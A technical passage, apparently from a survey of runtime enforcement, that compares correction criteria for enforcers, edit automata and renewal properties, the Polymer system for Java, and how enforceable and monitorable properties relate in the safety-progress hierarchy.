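Bielova and Massacci proposed a further requirement, predictability, to close part of the gap they had identified. An enforcer is predictable if similar inputs lead to similar outputs. The idea comes from continuity in calculus, where a small change in a function's argument produces only a small change in its value. Predictability is meant to rule out surprising outputs on runs that are almost good, as transparency already does for good runs.

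To apply the requirement to the simplified market, let the distance $d$ between two traces be the smallest number of transactions that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. If the first payment in a valid run $\sigma$ of $n$ transactions is corrupted, the corrupted run is at distance 1 from $\sigma$. The enforcer that keeps the longest valid prefix outputs nothing, which is at distance $n$ from $\sigma$, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large. The enforcer that drops faulty transactions outputs the other $n-1$ transactions, which is at distance 1 from $\sigma$. More generally, if an attempted run is at distance $k$ from some valid run, the second enforcer's output is at distance at most $k$ from that valid run.

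Because traces are discrete, the requirement is meaningful only if it allows input deviations of at least one step. With a smaller tolerance, the only input close enough to a valid run is that run itself, so every enforcer meets the requirement.

Predictability also depends heavily on the choice of distance. The enforcer that replaces a faulty transaction with a purchase of 100 apples passes the test above, because it too changes only one transaction per fault. A distance that takes quantities into account would exclude it. The requirement also does little to constrain the enforcer on a run with many faults, since such a run isn't close to any valid one. Where a bound on the number of errors per run is realistic, as in a hospital workflow with a fixed series of steps, an algorithm can use that bound to generate an edit automaton with a guaranteed degree of predictability.

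Related work restricts the policies instead. Iterative properties describe a good run as a sequence of good iterations, such as complete dispensing procedures. The enforcer can then remove a bad iteration and keep the others. This determines what happens after a fault, but only for policies that divide into separate iterations. Policy A doesn't divide this way, because a single `read` affects every later `send`.

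### Requiring the output to be at least as good as the input

Khoury and Tawbi's corrective enforcement extends the third clause of the definition to invalid runs. The output must be valid and must bear a stated relation to the input, whether or not the input was valid. In one version the relation is an equivalence. Under Ligatti and colleagues' condition, an invalid input is never equivalent to a valid output, so this version needs a different kind of equivalence. It must capture some aspect of the run that a correction should preserve, such as the set of completed purchases.

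In the other version the relation is a preorder $\sqsubseteq$, which is reflexive and transitive but need not be symmetric. Reading $\sigma \sqsubseteq \tau$ as "$\tau$ is at least as good as $\sigma$", the enforcer must produce for every input $\sigma$ an output $\tau$ with

$$\tau \in P \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma \sqsubseteq \tau .$$

For the market, one could let $\sigma \sqsubseteq \tau$ hold if every correct transaction in $\sigma$ occurs at least as many times in $\tau$. The enforcer that drops faulty transactions then passes, because its output contains all four correct purchases. The enforcer that keeps the longest valid prefix fails because it loses two of them.

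This is a much stronger guarantee than soundness and transparency give, but someone has to define the preorder for each policy, and it is easy to get wrong. The order just described counts only what the output preserves, so it also accepts the extra purchase of 100 apples. Penalizing transactions that the customer never attempted would fix this, but the penalty would have to exempt any actions the enforcer must insert to satisfy the policy, such as a required log entry after each sale. A preorder may also leave several outputs unranked against one another, and then the enforcer's designer still has to choose.

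Taleb et al. (2023) argue that a conventional enforcer is hard to build and hard to prove correct because it combines the policy, the limits on what it may change and the ranking of possible outputs. They split enforcement into three stages. The first generates the traces that the permitted changes could produce from the input, the second removes those that violate the policy, and the third ranks the rest. Someone who disagrees with the ranking can then replace it without changing the policy. The split makes the choice of correction visible, but it doesn't provide a criterion for that choice.

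### Making as few changes as possible

Aceto and colleagues look for a criterion that does not depend on the policy, starting from a stronger form of transparency. In their setting, a property applies to a system with all its possible behaviour. Transparency then requires a system that satisfies the property to behave the same with the enforcer as without it, at every stage of its execution.

Their server example shows what this leaves out. One faulty version of the server sometimes replies twice before logging. An enforcer could suppress the second reply and every later output, including log entries, while blocking nearly all inputs. This enforcer is sound, and it is transparent because it never changes the behavior of a server that obeys the rule. But the faulty server needed only one correction, because everything it would have done after the duplicate reply was acceptable.

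Aceto and colleagues therefore require *eventual transparency*. If the system under enforcement has produced a trace $t$, and its remaining behaviour satisfies whatever the property still requires after $t$, then the enforcer must not alter that remaining behaviour. Ordinary transparency is the special case in which $t$ is empty. Applied to whole transactions in the market, eventual transparency excludes the enforcer that keeps the longest valid prefix, because that enforcer suppresses the fourth and fifth purchases even though they are correct.

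Several enforcers can satisfy this requirement, so Aceto and colleagues also count modifications. They add one to the count for each action that an enforcer removes, adds or changes and, if the system gets stuck, for each action it can no longer perform. They compare three enforcers on a run with five visible actions, in which the server accepts two requests in a row, replies twice and writes a log entry.

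- The enforcer that suppresses all outputs and blocks almost all inputs stops the run at once and scores 5.
- The enforcer that corrects one fault and then shuts nearly everything down lets the first request in. It blocks the second, which leaves the server stuck, and scores 4.
- The third enforcer hides the second request from the outside and feeds the server a default value in its place, so that the server can continue. It later suppresses the duplicate reply and scores 2.

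An enforcer is *optimal* for a property if it is sound and eventually transparent, and no other sound and eventually transparent enforcer with the same or fewer powers scores lower on any run. For example, an enforcer that can only disable actions is not compared with one that can also rewrite them.

This standard is too strict for some simple rules, such as the rule that after an input on port `a`, the system may not accept an input on any other port. If a system is waiting for a forbidden input, the enforcer has to supply a default value on that port, or the system stops and all its remaining actions count as modifications. With infinitely many possible ports, an optimal enforcer would need a separate instruction for each, which no finite description can contain. Aceto and colleagues therefore use *weak optimality*, which compares enforcers only on systems that use a known, finite set of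 input ports. They prove that their algorithm always builds an enforcer that is weakly optimal among those that only disable actions.

The result covers safety properties written in one particular logic, so it does not apply to repairing a run that violates policy B. The count treats all actions alike. Suppressing a log entry adds as much to it as suppressing a payment, and replacing `take(3) pay(1)` with `take(100) pay(100)` adds two points, the same as dropping both actions. The restriction on powers rules out such a replacement when comparing enforcers that can only disable actions, but when enforcers may rewrite actions, the count alone does not distinguish the replacement from suppression.

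## What an enforcer that can suppress and insert actions can guarantee

A halting enforcer must make a final decision about each action when the system attempts it. An enforcer that can suppress and insert actions can postpone that decision, which lets it enforce more than safety properties. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker modelled such an enforcer as an edit automaton in *More Enforceable Security Policies*. It combines the powers of two simpler machines, one that can only suppress actions and one that can only insert them.

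### Two rules

An edit automaton has a finite or countably infinite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$ and a computable transition function. In the compact version that Ligatti and colleagues use, this function has the form

$$\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to Q \times (\Sigma \cup \{\varepsilon\}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for no output. Suppose the automaton is in state $q$ and the system attempts the action $a$. The value of $\delta(q,a)$ determines which of two rules applies:

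- **Insert.** If $\delta(q,a) = (q', b)$, the automaton outputs $b$ and moves to state $q'$. The attempted action $a$ stays where it is, so the automaton processes it again from the new state.
- **Suppress.** If $\delta(q,a) = (q', \varepsilon)$, the automaton removes $a$ from the input, outputs nothing and moves to $q'$.

These rules also cover accepting and halting. To accept $a$, the automaton inserts a copy of $a$ and then suppresses the original, so that $a$ takes effect once. To halt the system, it enters a state in which it suppresses every later action. An earlier version of the model listed accepting and halting as separate moves, but leaving them out makes proofs easier without reducing what the automaton can do.

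Both rules apply only when the system attempts an action. Once the system stops attempting actions, the automaton can't output anything more, even if an `answer` is still missing. Since the system may stop at any time, the output has to satisfy the property whenever the automaton finishes processing an action.

### Holding actions back

An edit automaton holds an action back by suppressing it, storing it and letting the system continue as if the action had taken effect. Once the whole attempted trace is valid, the automaton inserts the stored actions. Databases do the same when they record a transaction's changes in an intentions file and apply them only once the transaction is complete.

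*Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring* (Ligatti, 2006) applies the technique to a cash machine with three actions. `logBegin(n)` records that the machine is about to pay out $n$ dollars, `dispense(n)` pays them out, and `logEnd(n)` records that it has done so. A trace is valid if it consists of complete transactions, each with these three actions in this order and for the same amount. This is not a safety property, because `logBegin(20)` is invalid on its own but becomes valid when followed by `dispense(20)` and `logEnd(20)`. It is not a liveness property either, because a trace that starts with `dispense(20)` stays invalid whatever follows.

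Suppose the machine's software attempts a correct withdrawal of 20 dollars, then a faulty one in which it logs 40 dollars but tries to pay out 60. An enforcer that holds actions back handles them as follows.

| Attempted action | State afterwards | Buffer afterwards | Output at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `logBegin(20)` | begun, 20 | `logBegin(20)` | nothing |
| `dispense(20)` | payout pending, 20 | `logBegin(20) dispense(20)` | nothing |
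| `logEnd(20)` | idle | empty | `logBegin(20) dispense(20) logEnd(20)` |
| `logBegin(40)` | begun, 40 | `logBegin(40)` | nothing |
| `dispense(60)` | broken | `logBegin(40) dispense(60)` | nothing |
| `logEnd(40)` | broken | `logBegin(40) dispense(60) logEnd(40)` | nothing |

When the software attempts `logEnd(20)`, the automaton takes four steps. It inserts `logBegin(20)`, `dispense(20)` and `logEnd(20)` in that order, then suppresses the original `logEnd(20)`. The first customer therefore gets the money only after the software has attempted the closing log entry.

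The machine never dispenses the 60 dollars, but it also dispenses nothing for any later withdrawal, because no continuation makes the attempted trace valid again. Bielova and Massacci criticised this behaviour in the general construction.

Holding actions back works here only if the software attempts `logEnd(20)` before any cash has come out. If the software first waited for a sensor to confirm that the customer had taken the notes, it and the enforcer would wait for each other forever. An enforcer can't hold back some actions at all, such as a `tick` or an email whose reply the system needs before it can continue.

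### Renewal properties

The cash-machine policy belongs to a class that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, or renewal properties for short. A property $P$ is in this class if an infinite trace satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do:

$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma^\omega : \; \sigma \in P \iff \{\, i : \sigma_{\le i} \in P \,\} \text{ is infinite.}$$

An equivalent definition avoids counting. However far into the trace one looks, there is always another valid prefix at that point or later:

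$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma^\omega : \; \sigma \in P \iff \forall i \; \exists j \ge i : \; \sigma_{\le j} \in P .$$

The two definitions agree because a nonempty set of natural numbers is infinite exactly when it has no largest element. Neither definition restricts which finite traces are valid.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce every reasonable renewal property (one that is decidable on finite traces and satisfied by the empty trace), even if transparency means strict equality. The proof uses the general construction, which releases its buffered actions whenever the whole trace attempted so far is valid, so the output is always the longest valid prefix of that trace.

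There are four cases to check:

- If the attempted trace is finite and valid, its last action passes the test. The enforcer releases everything, and the output equals the input.
- If the trace is finite and invalid, the output is its longest valid prefix. Such a prefix always exists because the empty trace is valid.
- If the trace is infinite and valid, it has infinitely many valid prefixes. The enforcer empties its buffer infinitely often, so every action eventually takes effect and the output equals the input.
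- If the trace is infinite and invalid, it has only finitely many valid prefixes. After the longest of them, the enforcer never releases anything again, and the output is that finite, valid prefix.

Policy B (every `request` eventually gets an `answer`) is a renewal property, because an infinite trace satisfies it exactly when the trace keeps reaching points at which no request is open. If it does, every request is answered by the next such point. An edit automaton can therefore enforce policy B, although no halting enforcer can. It holds back each `request` until the system attempts the `answer`, but it doesn't make the system answer. If the answer never comes, the request never takes effect.

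### How close this is to the exact limit

Policy D (only `routine` actions from some point on) is not a renewal property. The infinite trace `send routine send routine …` violates it, but every prefix that ends in `routine` satisfies it. The system might stop after any of these prefixes, and transparency would then require the output to equal that prefix. If the system continues, an enforcer that meets this requirement outputs longer and longer prefixes, and so outputs the entire invalid trace. Therefore, no edit automaton can enforce policy D under strict equality.

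A property can also fail the renewal condition because some valid infinite trace has only finitely many valid prefixes. On such a trace, the enforcer usually can't output anything past the last valid prefix, because the system might stop and leave an invalid output.

There is one exception, which arises when only one valid trace remains possible after some prefix and the enforcer can compute all of that trace's actions. The enforcer can then stop processing input and insert the remaining actions itself in an endless loop. For example, suppose that only two traces satisfy a property, the empty trace and `routine routine routine …`. When the system attempts its first `routine`, the enforcer starts to output `routine` forever. If the system attempts `send` next, the enforcer never processes that attempt. The output is valid, and it equals the input whenever the input is valid.

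Ligatti and colleagues proved that, under strict equality, edit automata can enforce exactly the reasonable properties that meet the renewal condition or fall under this exception. In their view, the exception adds little to what edit automata can do. They found no comparably simple description for looser notions of equivalence, where their exact condition restates the automaton's behaviour as a recursive function.

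### Which requirements are renewal properties

Every safety property is a renewal property. If an infinite trace satisfies a safety property, so do all of its infinitely many prefixes. If the trace violates the property, some prefix violates it too, and so does every longer prefix. Edit automata can therefore enforce everything that halting enforcers can. The table compares the renewal class with safety and liveness.

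| Requirement | Safety | Liveness | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: no `send` after a `read` | yes | no | yes |
| Cash machine: only complete transactions | no | no | yes |
| Policy B: every `request` eventually gets an `answer` | no | yes | yes |
| A run that does anything eventually performs an audit | no | yes | yes |
| Policy D: only `routine` actions from some point on | no | yes | no |
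| Every run ends | no | yes | no |
| No run ends | no | yes | no |
| Every run ends, and none opens a private file | no | no | no |

To enforce the audit rule, the enforcer holds back every action until the first audit and lets everything pass afterward. If the system never performs an audit, nothing it attempts takes effect. The words "that does anything" are essential because they make the empty trace valid.

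Neither termination nor nontermination meets the renewal condition. If every run must end, an infinite trace is invalid even though all its finite prefixes are valid. If no run may end, the infinite trace is valid but has no valid finite prefixes.

Another example from Ligatti and colleagues is a policy for logging in to a computer. A user may obtain credentials any number of times and then log in, and may repeat this process indefinitely, but nobody may log in as root, the account with full control of the machine. A trace in which the user only obtains credentials is invalid until a login follows, so the policy isn't a safety property. No later action can make a trace valid after a root login, so the policy isn't a liveness property either. On a system without a root login action, the policy is a liveness property, and both versions are renewal properties.

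Ligatti and colleagues state that any policy built from transactions is a renewal property, but this is true only if it's clear when a transaction is over. Suppose a transaction is one `read` followed by any number of `routine` actions. Every nonempty prefix of the infinite trace `read routine routine …` is then a complete transaction, but the trace itself isn't a sequence of complete transactions, because its only transaction never ends. The cash machine avoids this problem because `logEnd` always closes a transaction.

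### What remains without delay

Precise enforcement allows no delay in valid runs. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Edit Automata* (2003) that edit automata can precisely enforce only safety properties if the system may attempt any sequence of actions.

To see why, suppose that a finite trace $\alpha$ is invalid. The system may stop after $\alpha$, so the enforcer must have changed or withheld something by then. Precise enforcement requires the enforcer to pass on each action of a valid trace as it occurs, so it is possible only if every longer trace that begins with $\alpha$ is also invalid. This makes the property a safety property.

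On such systems, edit automata can therefore enforce more than halting enforcers only by delaying or otherwise altering valid runs. This often breaks interactive programs. For example, a program that reads a configuration file needs the contents before it can take its next step, and an enforcer that holds back the `read` has no contents to return.

An enforcer can do more if it knows that some sequences never occur, for instance because a tool has already modified the program. Ligatti and colleagues consider a program with only three possible runs, in which it acquires a resource, uses it zero, one or two times, and releases it. Suppose a new rule permits at most one use and still requires the release. An enforcer that can only halt the program prevents the release when it stops the second use. An enforcer that can suppress actions drops the second use and lets the release through. One that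 can insert actions adds a release at that point and then halts the program. In each case the valid runs pass without delay.

### Enforcers with only one of the two powers

A suppression automaton can accept an action, drop it or halt the system, but it can't restore an action after dropping it. Under strict equality it enforces only safety properties, as a halting enforcer does. It may drop an action only if no continuation of the attempted trace is valid, since otherwise it would alter a valid run.

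An insertion automaton can accept an attempted action, add other actions or halt the system, but it can't drop an action and continue. When different traces count as equivalent, both kinds of automaton become more useful, and each can enforce properties that the other can't.

In one example from *Edit Automata*, users must log in with authentication. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated login alone, but two authenticated logins are not equivalent to one. A suppression automaton enforces this policy by dropping every unauthenticated login. If an authenticated login follows, the dropped login was unnecessary. If none follows, the output is empty and therefore valid.

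An insertion automaton can't enforce the login policy. It can't accept an unauthenticated login, because the system may then stop, and it can't halt the system, because an authenticated login may follow. Inserting an authenticated login doesn't help, because the automaton has no information about how many such logins the system will attempt later.

The San Francisco cable car is the reverse example. Passengers may board once and must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. Showing it twice is redundant but harmless. When a passenger tries to board without having shown a ticket, an insertion automaton adds the action of showing it to the driver. If the passenger later shows it anyway, the result is equivalent to the attempted run. A suppression automaton can't allow the boarding, because the passenger may never show a ticket, and it can't suppress the boarding,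 because the run would have been valid if the passenger had shown a ticket later.

Insertion therefore helps when repeating the added action does no harm, and suppression helps when a valid run doesn't need the dropped action. The market policy, in which customers may take apples and pay for them in either order, meets neither condition, so enforcing it requires both insertion and suppression. An insertion automaton fails when a customer pays first, because it can't accept the payment alone, halt, or add a `take(n)` that the customer may be about to attempt. A suppression automaton fails when a customer takes apples first.

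For precise enforcement on systems with restricted runs, however, insertion automata can enforce everything that suppression automata can, and more. If the rule for the resource requires at least one use, an insertion automaton can add a missing use before the release, which a suppression automaton can't do. In this setting, edit automata are no stronger than insertion automata.

Bauer and colleagues give two reasons suppression is still useful in practice. An insertion automaton has to compute a valid ending for the run before it halts the system, which may be difficult or impossible. Suppression can also change the run much less, since it may need to remove only one action, while the insertion automaton replaces everything that follows.

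An enforcer may also be unable to produce an action. Bauer and colleagues describe a fair exchange in which two parties must give each other signed documents. After the first party delivers its document, the enforcer can't insert the second party's signature because it doesn't have that party's private key.

### When every run is finite

In 2003, Ligatti and colleagues analyzed only finite runs, arguing that even web servers and operating systems eventually stop. The renewal condition concerns only infinite traces, so every property meets it when all runs are finite. The enforcer that holds actions back can then enforce every reasonable property, again under strict equality.

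This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because a property can require little or nothing once infinite traces are excluded. On finite traces, policy D requires only that a nonempty run end in `routine`. An enforcer can ensure this by holding each `send` until a `routine` follows, while the system alternates between the two until it stops. The rule that every run ends requires nothing, because all finite runs satisfy it.

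The delay can also last as long as the run. Suppose a job has at most a million steps, and its policy accepts a nonempty run only if the last action is an audit. If the job performs its only audit at the final step, the enforcer holds back all the earlier actions until then and releases everything at once. If the job crashes one step earlier, none of its work takes effect. Limiting the length of runs also limits the buffer and the waiting time, but the limit may be far too high to be useful. A job that needs an outside reply to continue may never reach the audit.

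Two years later, Ligatti and colleagues extended the theory to infinite runs and wrote that the finite model had not accurately captured what real systems can do. The extension let them compare edit automata with the standard classes of safety and liveness properties.

### Polymer

Ligatti also describes Polymer, a language and system for enforcing policies on Java programs. A tool rewrites the program's bytecode, the compiled form that the Java virtual machine runs, so that control passes to a policy before and after each security-relevant method call. The policy returns one of six suggestions, which correspond to the moves of an edit automaton.

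| Suggestion | Effect on the attempted call | Move of the edit automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | goes ahead, and the policy ignores it | accept |
| OK | goes ahead, and the policy may update its records | accept |
| Insertion | waits while another call runs, then the policy examines it again | insert |
| Replacement | does not run, and the program receives a substitute value | suppress |
| Exception | does not run, and the program receives a security exception | suppress |
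| Halt | does not run, and the program ends | suppress this and all later actions |

An enforcer can hold an action back by returning a value to the program, which then continues as if the call had run. In Ligatti's cash-machine policy, the enforcer does this for `logBegin` and `dispense`, then inserts the real calls once the transaction is certain to be valid. A second policy that goes beyond safety ensures that a program that writes to a file eventually gives it satisfactory contents.

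The cash-machine code assumes that the inserted calls complete normally. If `logBegin(20)` ran and `dispense(20)` then failed with an exception, the output would stop in the middle of a transaction and violate the policy. The renewal theorem doesn't cover this failure, because in the model every action the automaton outputs takes effect. Ligatti notes that the code can be made more robust by catching exceptions.

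Ligatti's largest test used a policy of about 1,800 lines to secure Pooka, an email program with about 50,000 lines of code, without changing its source code. Among other things, the policy restricts network connections and requires the user to confirm the recipients of outgoing mail. The slowdown was rarely noticeable. The test suggests that Polymer is a practical tool, but because this policy is a safety property, it gives no evidence about holding actions back in a large program.

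Ligatti also measured each source of overhead separately. Preparing all 28,742 methods in the standard Java libraries took 107 seconds, but Polymer does this only once, even if the policy later changes. Loading other classes took 12 milliseconds on average, twice the usual time. Passing control to a policy and back took about 0.62 milliseconds, so most of the overhead at run time comes from the policy's own computations.

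Combining edit automata is harder than combining halting enforcers, because one automaton may insert actions that violate another's policy. Bauer and colleagues point out that this can't happen if the automata deal with separate sets of actions. Polymer can also combine policies whose sets of actions overlap. It carries out any insertions first and has the combined policy check the inserted calls too. If there are none, it follows the more restrictive suggestion, and if the policies suggest different replacements, it throws an exception.

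Ligatti developed these rules from experience and did not prove that the combination enforces both policies. No rule for combining enforcers could guarantee this in general, because for some pairs of renewal properties, no edit automaton can enforce both. This happens, for example, when a system must eventually release each of two resources and their uses keep overlapping.

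## Why the enforceable and the monitorable properties differ

An edit automaton can enforce policy B (every `request` eventually gets an `answer`), but no monitor can reach a final verdict on it. Neither the set of enforceable properties nor the set of monitorable properties contains the other, even though an enforcer has to evaluate the trace as a monitor does and then also act on the result. Falcone and colleagues located both sets within the safety-progress hierarchy, which Chang, Manna and Pnueli had developed to classify properties of infinite traces.

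### The safety-progress hierarchy

The division into safety and liveness sorts properties by when a violation becomes final. The safety-progress hierarchy instead sorts them by how many prefixes of a satisfying trace must be good, meaning that they belong to a chosen set $\psi$ of finite traces. There are four ways to build a property of infinite traces from any such set.

| Class | An infinite trace satisfies the property when | Example |
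|---|---|---|
| Safety | all its prefixes are good | no `send` after a `read` (policy A) |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix is good | an `answer` comes at some point |
| Response | infinitely many prefixes are good | every `request` eventually gets an `answer` (policy B) |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are good | only `routine` actions from some point on (policy D) |

Obligation properties combine safety and guarantee properties with "and" and "or", as in "either the system never sends anything, or an answer comes at some point". Reactivity properties combine response and persistence properties in the same way. Strong fairness, for example, means that a process that requests a resource infinitely often also receives it infinitely often. Reactivity is the largest class and contains every property expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifying traces.

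Every guarantee property is also a response property and a persistence property. Once a trace has a good prefix, counting all longer prefixes as good doesn't change the property, and it makes "at least one", "infinitely many" and "all but finitely many" equivalent. Safety properties also belong to both classes, by a similar argument that counts a prefix as good only if all shorter ones are. Obligations belong to both as well. Negation turns safety into guarantee and response into persistence, since a trace without infinitely many good prefixes has only bad ones from some point on.

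A runtime mechanism observes only finite traces, so Falcone and colleagues extended each class to cover them. In a response property, a finite trace is valid if it is good and has arbitrarily long good continuations. For policy B, this means no request is open when the trace ends.

### When a monitor can reach a verdict

The classical definition of monitorability comes from Pnueli and Zaks (2006). Say that a finite trace *settles* a property if all its continuations satisfy the property or none does, where the continuations may be finite or infinite and include the trace itself. A property is monitorable if every finite trace has a finite continuation that settles it:

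$$\forall \alpha \in \Sigma^* \; \exists \beta \in \Sigma^* : \; (\forall \tau \in \Sigma^\infty : \alpha\beta\tau \in P) \;\lor\; (\forall \tau \in \Sigma^\infty : \alpha\beta\tau \notin P).$$

If a run reaches a point from which no continuation determines whether the property holds, the monitor can never give a final verdict, so there is no reason to keep it running.

Every safety property is monitorable. For any finite trace $\alpha$, if some continuation violates the property, the violation becomes final after finitely many steps, and a finite continuation of $\alpha$ that includes those steps settles the property. If no continuation violates it, $\alpha$ already settles it. Guarantee properties are monitorable too, because their negations are safety properties and a trace that settles a property also settles its negation.

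Combining monitorable properties with "and" or "or" gives another monitorable property. We can extend $\alpha$ until it settles one of the two properties, then extend the result until it settles the other. The final trace settles both, and therefore any combination of them, so all obligation properties are monitorable. Andreas Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had earlier shown this only for safety and guarantee properties.

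Some monitorable properties are not obligations. Falcone and colleagues give the example of policy B with an added ban on sending a second request before the first is answered. This is a response property that no combination of safety and guarantee properties can express. It is monitorable because any finite trace can be followed by two requests in a row, which violate the property whatever happens next.

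### When an enforcer can guarantee a property

Falcone and colleagues define enforcement by its result. An enforcer must leave a valid trace unchanged and cut an invalid one down to its longest valid prefix. An infinite trace with infinitely many valid prefixes has no longest one, so they call a property enforceable only if no invalid infinite trace is of this kind:

$$\forall \sigma \in \Sigma^\omega : \; \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n \; \forall i > n : \; \sigma_{\le i} \notin P .$$

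If an invalid trace has no valid prefix, the enforcer outputs nothing. Falcone and colleagues wanted a limit that holds for every enforcer that behaves this way, so the criterion does not mention suppression, insertion or any other power. They conclude that the enforceable properties are exactly the response properties.

One half of the proof follows from the definitions. If an infinite trace violates a response property, only finitely many of its prefixes are good. Every valid finite trace is good, so only finitely many of them are valid, and the criterion holds.

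The other half uses a Streett automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one action at a time. In its simplest form it has two sets of marked states, $R$ and $P$ (this $P$ is not the property). A finite trace is valid if it ends in a state from either set. An infinite trace is valid if it visits $R$ infinitely often or if, from some point on, it stays within $P$. A response automaton has no $P$ states, and a persistence automaton has no $R$ states.

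Suppose that the property of such an automaton meets the criterion. Move all the $P$ states into $R$. The automaton still accepts the same finite traces, and it accepts the same infinite ones for the following reasons:

- A valid infinite trace visited $R$ infinitely often or eventually stayed in $P$. Either way, it visits the enlarged set infinitely often, so it remains valid.
- An invalid infinite trace has only finitely many valid prefixes, by the criterion. It therefore visits marked states only finitely often and remains invalid.

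The automaton now has no $P$ states, so the property was a response property all along.

### Four policies, four combinations

The two conditions are independent. To fill all four combinations, add an action `delete`, which removes a file, and one more policy:

- Policy E: from some point on, only `routine` actions occur, and no `delete` ever occurs.

A finite trace satisfies policy E if it contains no `delete` and is either empty or ends in `routine`.

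| | Monitorable | Not monitorable |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforceable** | Policy A: no `send` after a `read` | Policy B: every `request` eventually gets an `answer` |
| **Not enforceable** | Policy E: only `routine` actions from some point on, and never a `delete` | Policy D: only `routine` actions from some point on |

Policy A is both monitorable and enforceable. It is monitorable because appending `read send` to any finite trace ensures a violation that no later action can undo. It is enforceable because an invalid infinite trace has a first forbidden `send`, and its longest valid prefix ends just before that action.

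Policy B is enforceable but not monitorable. In an invalid infinite trace, some request never gets an answer. No prefix that includes this request is valid, so the trace has a longest valid prefix, which ends at the last earlier point with no open request. But no finite trace determines whether its continuations satisfy the policy, because appending `answer` always gives a valid trace and appending `request` always gives an invalid one.

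Policy E is monitorable because a `delete` can follow any finite trace and makes the violation final. It is not enforceable because some traces that violate it have no longest valid prefix. The infinite trace `send routine send routine …` violates the policy without any `delete`, yet every prefix that ends in `routine` is valid.

**Policy D is neither enforceable nor monitorable.** The same trace shows that it is not enforceable. It is not monitorable because any finite trace becomes valid when `routine` follows and invalid when `send` follows.

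The two kinds of property differ because a monitor can give a final verdict only if that verdict holds for every possible future of the system, whereas an enforcer only has to check that what it has released so far is acceptable. The enforcer does not have to predict whether an `answer` will come, because it can hold back the `request` until one does. If none comes, the output ends at an acceptable point, whatever the system attempts later.

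Policy E is easier to monitor than to enforce. Classical monitorability requires only that a verdict remain possible, and one always does because a `delete` can always occur. An enforcer must produce a valid output on every run, including runs without a `delete`. On those runs it has to enforce policy D, under which each release is acceptable but the resulting infinite trace can be invalid.

Negation also shows that the two sets cannot be the same. The negation of a monitorable property is always monitorable, because the verdicts "true" and "false" swap. The negation of an enforceable property, however, may not be enforceable. For example, "the system reads infinitely often" is a response property and so enforceable, but its negation, "the system reads only finitely often", is a persistence property that fails the criterion for enforceability.

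### Verdicts that a monitor can take back

Classical monitorability is a weak guarantee. A monitor for policy E reports every `delete`, but it reports nothing if the system sends messages forever. On a system that has no `delete` action, policies D and E coincide, and the monitor is useless. So a property can be monitorable only because of an event that never happens in practice. In *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier suggest considering only the futures that a prior analysis of the program has not ruled out.

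The classical definition also leaves out information that a monitor could easily provide. For example, under the obligation "either the system never sends anything, or an answer comes at some point", a system that stops after `routine routine` has complied, but one that stops after `routine send` has not. A classical monitor reports "undecided" in both cases, because an `answer` could still follow.

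Falcone and colleagues therefore propose an alternative definition, under which a property is monitorable with a given set of verdicts if no valid finite trace receives the same verdict as an invalid one. They use four verdicts. "True" and "false" are final, while "currently true" and "currently false" apply if the system stops now but may change if it continues. With these verdicts, every property in the hierarchy is monitorable, because a valid trace receives "true" or "currently true" and an invalid one receives "false" or "currently false".

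The same verdicts can control an enforcer. Falcone and colleagues build both mechanisms from one automaton and assign an operation to each verdict. On "currently true", the enforcer releases the stored actions and the current one. On "currently false", it stores the current action. On "false", it halts the system, and on "true", it lets everything through and can switch itself off. For policy B, the mechanisms behave as follows.

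| Attempted action | Classical verdict | Four-valued verdict | Output of the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `routine` | undecided | currently true | `routine` |
| `request` | undecided | currently false | nothing |
| `routine` | undecided | currently false | nothing |
| `answer` | undecided | currently true | `request routine answer` |

The classical column never changes, however long the run, while the revocable verdicts give the enforcer exactly the information it needs here. They are not sufficient for every policy. Under policy D, an enforcer that followed them on `send routine send routine …` would eventually output the whole invalid trace.

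### What counts as monitoring

In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues compare the definitions in the literature by what each guarantees about the monitor. They find that even the classical definition has two readings. Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability relative to a particular finite trace, and later researchers usually require it for all finite traces. But Pnueli and Zaks called a property non-monitorable if it is monitorable for no finite trace, which suggests that one suitable trace is enough to make a property monitorable.

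The readings differ for a property such as "either an `answer` comes before any `send`, or the system reads infinitely often". The trace `answer` settles this property, but if a `send` comes first, no finite continuation can settle it. The choice of reading does not affect the four policies, because a finite trace can always settle A and E but never B or D.

A stricter requirement is that the monitor detect every violation, or else every satisfaction. Aceto and colleagues prove that only safety and guarantee properties allow this. If the monitor must detect both, the only properties left are the one that every trace satisfies and the one that no trace satisfies. This is because the monitor would have to give a final verdict on the empty trace, and every other trace continues the empty one.

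How the two sets relate therefore depends on the notion of monitoring.

| What the monitor must be able to do | Which of the four policies qualify | Relation to the enforceable properties |
|---|---|---|
| Detect every violation, or every satisfaction | A | all monitorable properties are enforceable |
| Still reach a final verdict from every point (classical) | A, E | neither set contains the other |
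| Reach a final verdict on at least one trace | A, E | neither set contains the other |
| Distinguish valid from invalid finite traces, with four verdicts | A, B, D, E | all enforceable properties are monitorable |

The four-valued definition, in the last row, gives the weakest guarantee about final verdicts. Aceto and colleagues point out that it counts a requirement like policy D as monitorable, even though no sound monitor for that requirement ever reaches a final verdict. It suits someone who wants to know whether it would be acceptable to stop the system now, while the definition in the first row suits someone who wants an alarm on real violations.

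Aceto and colleagues also corrected a claim by Falcone and colleagues that, with only the three classical verdicts, the alternative definition covers exactly the safety and guarantee properties. The property "the trace is finite" is a counterexample. It has no invalid finite traces, so no valid finite trace can share a verdict with an invalid one, and it meets the definition trivially. But it is neither a safety nor a guarantee property. The result for four verdicts does not depend on the mistaken claim.

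Monitorability also depends on whether finite traces count as complete runs. If they do, no finite trace settles "every run ends", since the system may still stop or continue forever. If only infinite traces count, no trace satisfies this property, so a monitor can report "false" before the run begins. The table classifies all four policies the same way under either convention.

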